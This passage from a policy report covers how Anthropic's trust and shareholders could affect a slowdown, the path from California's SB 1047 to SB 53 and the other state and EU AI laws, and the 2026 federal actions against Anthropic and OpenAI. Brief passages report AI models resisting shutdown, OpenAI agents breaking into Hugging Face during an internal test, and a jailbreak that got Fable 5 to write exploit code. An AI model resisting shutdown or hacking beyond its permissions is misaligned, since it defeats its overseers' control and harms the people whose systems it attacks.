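The founders' 50.1% wouldn't let them vote the four directors out. But one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval, Zinner notes, so the trustees might not be able to replace all four quickly. One of the four seats was also vacant in early October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have decided a three-to-three vote himself.

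If the founders wanted to slow down and the trustees didn't, Amodei could delay a training run unless the board stopped him, because the founders run the company. The trust's directors could overrule and dismiss him by the same steps. This is less likely, because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they might believe that a delay would help China or keep useful medicines from patients.

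If the trust and the founders agreed on a slowdown, public shareholders couldn't stop it. They could only complain, sue with little hope of winning, or sell their shares. If both wanted to race, no other shareholder could make the company slow down.

It is also unclear which decisions would reach the board. Frazier hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If managers can release one without asking the board, four cautious directors might find out too late to stop it.

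### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. In 2023, Anthropic said that large enough majorities of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish how large they had to be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might therefore be powerless. If investors could abolish it whenever it got in their way, its seats on the board would give it little power.

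In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

The prospectus addresses much of the criticism, because outside investors can't outvote the founders and so can't overrule the trust by themselves. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can. If he's right, Anthropic has shifted the risk of the trust being overruled from investors who want a return to the people who run the company, and has given its employees the deciding vote.

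In the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, employees had no vote and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they might also be able to win legally. On the other hand, they would make it harder for the founders to remove the trust against the staff's wishes. Which effect matters more depends on what the employees want at the time, and many of them own shares.

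### Pressures that the share classes don't remove

A shareholder with no vote can still be a lender, supplier or customer. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. The figure rose to about $900 billion in the final prospectus, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, an average of nearly $1.4 billion a week, or about $8 billion over a six-week pause.

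A pause wouldn't waste the whole $8 billion, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or study safety. The $131 billion it had before the listing and the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from it would together cover the year's commitments about three and a half times. The remaining commitments, about $830 billion, equal about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic can pay them only if revenue keeps growing or somebody lends it more.

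Some of Anthropic's financing depends directly on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a slowdown hurt revenue, Anthropic could lose money it had counted on. Google reduced this problem by buying shares at the listing, which turned $10 billion of its promised financing into cash. Anthropic could still request another $10 billion of that financing.

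Broadcom, which supplies chips, offers up to $42 billion in loans to help pay for them. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it borrowed $10 billion on those terms, it would owe about $15.4 billion after five years. Such loans make a delay easier at first but more expensive later. Contracts like these give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but Zinner cautions that this doesn't prove any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

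Employees' shareholdings create pressure from inside the company. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall would cost each founder $2 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The same fall would cost an employee with 20,000 shares $166,000, which might matter more to them than $2 billion does to a founder. A falling share price would also make Anthropic's job offers less attractive, because part of the pay is in shares. Hobart (2026) argues more generally in *Understanding Anthropic* that a company consists of people, and that an owner can't easily make them do what they don't want to do.

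As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company won't slow down alone and is counting on AI that improves AI, so investors have reason to expect it to move fast. But Anthropic also told them, on the first page, that it must balance their interests against those of others. It warned that AI models, including its own, have shown "unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviors", such as attempts to resist shutdown.

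Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the listing can recover losses if the prospectus was misleading about something important. This is the strongest claim Anthropic's shareholders have, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect the company against it. But a company is liable under this law for misleading investors about its plans, not for slowing down, so one that says clearly that it may give up profits for safety has a good defence when it does. If Mowshowitz is right that the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, the company has made caution legally riskier than it needed to be.

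Eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced a delay to its next large training run, so its statements to investors evidently didn't prevent a short delay.

### Meta and Google

Other AI developers are also largely free of shareholder control, though they are not public benefit corporations. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2024. Advertising also brings both companies large profits, about $62 billion for Meta and $100 billion for Alphabet that year, so they have had less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to persuade new investors to fund their research.

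Zuckerberg could therefore slow Meta's AI work, and the other shareholders could not vote him out for it. He would need to give a business reason, but the law requires little more. Meta and Alphabet have nevertheless kept racing, which suggests that shareholder pressure isn't the main reason they do. Their leaders may fear losing to a rival, or may think that faster progress is good.

The same control protects founders from shareholders who want more caution. Investors can put proposals to a vote at annual meetings, and some have asked companies to report on the risks of AI. A proposal on misinformation from AI won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023. A broader one, asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, won 37.5% in February 2024. Misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet won less than 20% that year.

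The low figures at Meta and Alphabet partly reflect the founders' votes. If a founder casts 60% of all votes against a proposal and it gets 17%, more than 40% of the other votes supported it. But even Apple's investors voted only on whether they wanted a report, and such votes are normally advisory, so directors may ignore them. At Anthropic, the founders could defeat a proposal even if all Class A votes were cast for it.

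## California's SB 1047 and the AI laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made it illegal to train or release an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted weaker laws. Under these laws, the largest companies must explain how they deal with dangerous models, but they still decide for themselves whether to build and release them.

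### What the bill first required

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train. GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, probably took about a fifth as many. The bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one that took 10^26 operations in 2024, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by training more efficiently.

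Unless a developer could reasonably rule out that its model would be dangerous, it had to do four things before training began:

- protect the model against theft;
- make sure it could shut down every copy under its control;
- write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run;
- refrain from training at all if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI committed by itself. The developer had to repeat the test before releasing the model.

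The bill left developers to judge the risk themselves, so they would not need a licence. A senior executive would have to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could also order a company to shut down or delete a model.

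### How it lost its force

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in many AI startups, wrote to Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken American leadership. Eight California Democrats in Congress, named in a letter from House Science Committee Democrats, wrote to Newsom about their objections.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. So did Elon Musk, although his company xAI would have been subject to it.

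In July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might force companies to adopt the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a bad plan led to a disaster.

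Liability is limited as a deterrent because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that would cost ten times what the company is worth deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it. Anthropic did propose letting the state act before a catastrophe if one was imminent, but by then it might be hard to prevent.

Wiener accepted many of the changes in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of one of the sponsors:

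- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its main tasks.
- The penalty of perjury disappeared too.
- The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- The bill no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion as something a court could order.

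The text that the California Legislature passed also covered fewer models. Training now had to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10^26 operations, and the bill dropped the clause about equally capable models. It no longer explicitly banned developers from starting to train a model that was too risky, but they still had to take precautions before training, and the attorney general could ask a court for an order to stop a violation.

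One strict rule survived. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. On the natural reading, a company couldn't have used such a model to help build its successor, so the rule could have slowed development as well as sales.

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in August that the amended SB 1047 was about halfway between the original bill and what the company had asked for. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain, and it still disliked the attorney general's power to seek orders before any harm had occurred.

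### The veto and the objections on the merits

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. He thought the bill could create "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

His point about small models was reasonable. A model trained only on biological data might help somebody design a virus even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. That justifies adding rules for such models, but it doesn't justify exempting large ones. His point about use is weaker for this kind of risk, because a general-purpose model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it for harmless tasks.

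Newsom accepted that California might need to act alone and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto and also called safety rules critical, but said this bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

The objection about open models was stronger. Meta and others publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. The bill would still have required the developer to take reasonable care to keep other people's modified versions from causing critical harm, unless those people spent more than $10 million on computing for their changes. Critics feared that companies would stop publishing their best models and that startups and universities would lose access to them.

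Wiener's amendments dealt with part of this. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that developers controlled, and developers weren't responsible for harm that their model hadn't materially helped to cause. But a cautious lawyer might still have advised against publishing. In an August letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats cited a federal report that had found too little evidence to justify restricting open models.

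Whether this would have been good or bad depends on the model. The bill was meant to discourage the publication of any model that could help someone kill thousands of people and whose safeguards users could remove cheaply. The critics had a good case about the open models of 2024, which weren't known to be that capable, but a weaker one about later models.

### What became law

Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, so he can't have objected to all regulation by size. He may have thought a rule that covers the wrong models does less damage if it mainly requires disclosure.

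Under SB 53, a company whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties.

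SB 53 could hold back a dangerous model if the company's own framework promised to do so, because breaking the framework violates the law. But the company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the largest fine by 90%, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

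| | Who has the main duties | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 as passed (vetoed)** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | A court could stop training or release at the attorney general's request |
| **SB 53** | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | None |
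| **RAISE Act as passed** | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | A court could stop a release at the attorney general's request |
| **RAISE Act as finally signed** | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | No ban on risky releases |

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also covers large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028, which no other state requires. In California and New York, outsiders rely mostly on what a company reports about itself. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them gives an official the power to refuse permission for a training run or a release.

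The fines are tiny for the leading AI companies. With annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI earns enough to pay California's maximum fine in ten and a half minutes and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation in about half an hour. If OpenAI had broken SB 1047 twice with models that each cost $1 billion in computing, the second fine could have reached $300 million, or a little over two days' revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost a company more than any of the fines that became law. If Anthropic published a false safety report, that could also help shareholders who wanted to sue.

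A large gap in SB 53 became clear within a year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the law didn't cover the incident. Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 treats the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. After the hack, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

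### Do the best models escape the threshold?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier. This surprised people who had assumed that leading models were far above that threshold. The figure includes training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

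The laws probably still apply to Anthropic. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan was describing most of the models, not all. One commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic must have a framework and follow it.

The duties to publish a risk report and to report incidents may not cover all of Anthropic's models, though. They apply to frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold is exempt, however capable it is. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but it can also stop doing so.

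California's law counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and other major changes together with those used in the original training run. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it. The law covers the improved model because the total is 1.2 × 10^26, although each stage was below the threshold. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations, the law doesn't cover it, even if the new model is better. The RAISE Act as first passed made it harder to avoid coverage this way by including some models trained on a frontier model's outputs.

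The companies most likely to escape the law completely are those that never train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Their number could grow as training becomes more efficient. The LessWrong commenter guesses that recent improvements let a developer do with 10^26 operations what used to take three times as many. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the requirement to a third of 10^26, well below the threshold. backslashN worries that these efficiency gains also undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller ones are easier to hide.

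Newsom's warning about smaller models therefore looks more justified than it did in 2024, but SB 53, the law he signed, has the same weakness. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have handled smaller models better because it covered those that matched a large model's performance, although a developer can't be sure before training how well a model will perform. The version the legislature passed would have required a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027. Under SB 53, officials can only recommend changes to the legislature.

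A regulator could also use a more direct measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the discussion but noted that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

### Pressure from Washington, campaign money and Brussels

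State AI laws also face federal pressure. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that passed burdensome ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer. The order may have helped make those laws milder, but New York and California had their own reasons to avoid offending the industry.

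Technology investors and executives have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, wants one national policy instead of differing state laws. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

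Anthropic's donation alone was twenty times California's largest fine. Money on this scale can influence laws even when the candidates it supports lose, because other legislators see the political risk of sponsoring a strict bill. But the AI industry was spending on both sides, so the total is weak evidence of which rules it wants.

The European Union has stronger powers, but it has also delayed some of its rules. The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delay affects how businesses use AI more than how frontier companies develop it.

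The separate EU rules for general-purpose models remained. They presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models that used less. It can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about what it takes in over eleven days. The company could still use a withdrawn model for research in California.

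### Proposals to go further

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would demand before then:

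- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without their intending it. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

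Only the SAFE AI Act would directly address the pace of development, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Amodei fears that a dangerous group of AI agents could emerge within 6 to 12 months, and on that timetable most of the law would take effect too late.

Anthropic had circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Earlier that year, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block a release after outside testing. But according to The Next Web, the leaked draft would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite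 it.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

A victory would hold back development itself at five of the largest companies at once, without waiting for a legislature. It would also be an unusual use of consumer law. Under California's main statute on unfair competition, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. A judge may also doubt that a court should decide how fast an industry develops while legislators are debating the question. The leaders' warnings about the technology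 are awkward for the companies, but they are not admissions of breaking the law.

### Weakening the rules, or shutting out rivals?

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. Some think the companies weaken every rule that might restrain them. Others think the leading companies want strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

The history of SB 1047 gives the first charge a lot of support. Many of the changes that Anthropic requested in July 2024 appeared either in the version that passed or in SB 53 a year later:

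| Anthropic's request in 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | No division, but another agency had some of its powers | No division |
| Before any harm, enforcement mainly of honesty and of the company's own plan | Fines only for harm or imminent threats, but court orders possible earlier | Fines for dishonesty, missing disclosures or breaking the company's own framework |
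| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Duty kept | No duty |
| A poor safety plan counts against a company after a disaster | Yes | No such rule |

SB 53 is therefore close to what Anthropic wanted in 2024, except that it lacks the liability rule that Anthropic called the core of its proposal. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether the changes moved the law away from the public interest. Dropping an untested agency may have been sensible, but it is harder to see how the public gained when New York removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53's resemblance to Anthropic's proposal also does not prove that Anthropic caused each change, since other companies, legislators and academics pressed for a milder law too.

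David Sacks makes the opposite charge, that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days after he spoke, Kaplan revealed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, so that threshold is much closer to the frontier than Sacks thought.

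His concern about cost is still fair. SB 1047 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. At the same price per operation, a model at 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which many startups could raise. If outside testing cost $2 million, it would add 20% to that model's cost but only 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Lawmakers can avoid this by having the government pay for the tests or by exempting companies with low revenue, as California and New York do for the main duties in their laws.

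Anthropic's safety concerns and commercial interests also align on open models. It has never published the weights of a model, so free competitors can only take customers from it. In July 2026 most of the industry signed an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google joined after a few days, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, accused it of opposing a ban in name while seeking to forbid everything that makes open models useful. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public, so Anthropic might hold the same view even if it had nothing to gain. Either way, its motive doesn't settle whether a particular restriction is justified.

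So far the laws fit the first charge much better. The state laws place their main duties on the richest companies and cost them little, so they do little to keep out startups. A law that requires approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act, is more likely to shut out rivals, because a slow or expensive approval process would hurt a company with one model and little cash far more than it would hurt Google.

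## US government orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

No state AI law lets an official stop a model, but a federal order led Anthropic to shut down two in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company was ordered to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the full release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

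The government needed no new law for either step. Earlier in the year, it had also used existing powers to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for certain purposes.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the order. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald.

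The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. According to David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws.

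Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, because attackers could have used a weaker model. The government may still have had reason to worry that a jailbreak that first produced something harmless might produce something much worse after a week of refinement, given what the underlying model can do.

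### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its export rules, the department can send an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

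The order also covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. Export law allows this because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as a release under export rules. People who use Fable 5 send it questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also exempts machine-readable software from the rule on deemed exports, even though experts can sometimes work out the original code from it. The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies could use their access to copy the model through distillation. But one of the rules that Commerce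 cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is at least plausible, especially for the weights. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated instead. Defying an export order can lead to criminal penalties, and a lawsuit can take months, so even a company with a good case has strong reasons to comply first.

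### What Anthropic gave and what it lost

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic reports that government testers judged both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government had to withdraw the model within hours.

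Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In practice, officials will get early access to its most capable models, as well as computing power for their own tests. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

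The suspension seems to have done Anthropic little lasting financial harm. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central revenue forecast unchanged, because Anthropic's fastest-growing product, the programming tool Claude Code, ran on models that the order didn't cover. But FutureSearch lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value. Before the order, it gave Anthropic a 90% chance of being worth more than $750 billion three months after listing its shares. That threshold fell to $627 billion after the order, then recovered to about $720 billion once Fable 5 was back. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

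The exact amount of revenue Anthropic lost is unknown. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to depend on it. A suspension after six months would have hurt far more. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue.

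### The request to OpenAI

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told officials to set up a voluntary process in which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them. It also ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

That process didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict an unreleased model.

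OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the government approved each company. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not under limits this severe. The limits applied to all three versions of the model, even the cheapest. The versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, differ in power and price.

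Commerce Department testers then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't say what the changes were, so it is hard to judge whether the delay made the model safer.

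Officially, OpenAI could have refused the government's request. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market, and a company in OpenAI's position would probably treat a request as an order. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

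### Releases, research and rivals

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Order under export law | Request |
| **Who lost access** | Foreigners by law, all users in practice | Everyone except about 20 companies |
| **Length** | 18 days | 13 days |
| **Effect on the company's own research** | Some foreign staff couldn't use the models | None known |
| **Training of new models** | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

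The government held back releases much more than research. The exception was Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom still couldn't use its most advanced models in late June, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. If a quarter of Anthropic's researchers were affected and worked half as fast without the models, the company would have lost an eighth of its research for 18 days, or a little over two days' work. It would have lost about six and a half weeks' work if the order had lasted a year.

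Export law could therefore slow research at an American company, but clumsily, because it would take tools away from people based on their nationality, whether they were making models more powerful or safer. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

The Hugging Face incident showed that a check on releases can miss models a company doesn't plan to release. One of the two OpenAI models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The break-in happened during an internal test, so officials who looked only at products about to go on sale would have had no reason to examine the prototype.

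No rival clearly gained from either delay. OpenAI might have won customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but it was soon under limits too, and Fable 5 came back eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Meta and SpaceX's AI division both released updated models in the week of the GPT-5.6 launch, but they were still trying to catch up. A delay of two or three weeks is short even compared with the leads American companies hold over one another. The orders did not apply to Chinese developers, so a suspension of many months could have had a very different result.

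### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In February, Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

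The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems. The label can stop defence contractors from using a company's products in their military work, so it does much more damage than cancelling a contract. The Pentagon was entitled to buy AI elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but it is much less clear that those terms made Anthropic a danger to national security. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious".

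Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic was still in court when the export order came in June.

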